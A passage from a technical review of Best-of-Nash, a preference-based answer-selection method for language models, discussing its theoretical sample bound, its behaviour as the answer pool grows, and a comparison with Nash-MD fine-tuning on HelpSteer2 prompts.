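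On HelpSteer2, replacing the Borda rule with the equilibrium added 0.9 points. So if the 4-point advantage in the matched experiment (68% against 64%) is real, most of it probably comes from the preference model, which can compare two answers side by side, rather than from how the method handles cyclic preferences.

The theory behind Best-of-Nash adds little to the experimental evidence for language models. Hosseini and colleagues prove that its output is close to the true Nash policy if the preference model is accurate and N is at least 4 · log(2/ε) · C, where ε is the preference model's typical error and C is one divided by the probability of the rarest response that the language model can write. If that probability is 10^−30, N must be more than 10^30. The guarantee is therefore practical only for models with a short list of possible answers, and it doesn't support the language model experiments,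 which used 64 or 128 samples.

Best-of-Nash is also meant to avoid a known weakness of best-of-N, which is that a larger pool of answers is more likely to contain one that the reward model scores too highly. On summaries, Best-of-Nash kept improving as the pool grew to 64 answers. But if the preference model wrongly favors one answer over every other in the pool, Best-of-Nash would always return that answer.

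#### Compared with fine-tuning

Hosseini and colleagues then compared Best-of-Nash with a model fine-tuned with Nash-MD. Both started from the same small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and used the same preference model, with prompts from HelpSteer2.

| Method | Wins | Draws | Losses | Win rate, with draws as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.0% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 34.2% |
| Nash-MD | 14.0% | 55.0% | 31.0% | 41.5% |
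| Best-of-Nash, 64 answers | 29.0% | 43.0% | 28.0% | 50.5% |

Nash-MD mostly turned losses into draws. A draw here means the judge's verdict changed when the answers swapped places. Best-of-Nash more than doubled the number of clear wins.

This result isn't evidence against equilibrium training in general. The fine-tuned model was trained for one pass over the data with a single set of hyperparameters, including β = 0.5, a setting that only tied with RLHF in the summarisation experiment. Best-of-Nash also generates 64 answers to every prompt and makes 2,016 comparisons between them, while the fine-tuned model generates one answer. Training happens once, but Best-of-Nash repeats this extra computation every time somebody asks a question. Neither method uses a Bradley-Terry reward, so the result isn't evidence for or against reward-based training.

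On the summarisation prompts, Hosseini and colleagues compared Best-of-Nash with a version of the same Llama 3 model trained on other datasets with ordinary DPO, a score-based method. Best-of-Nash needed dozens of samples per prompt to match the DPO model, which generated only one.
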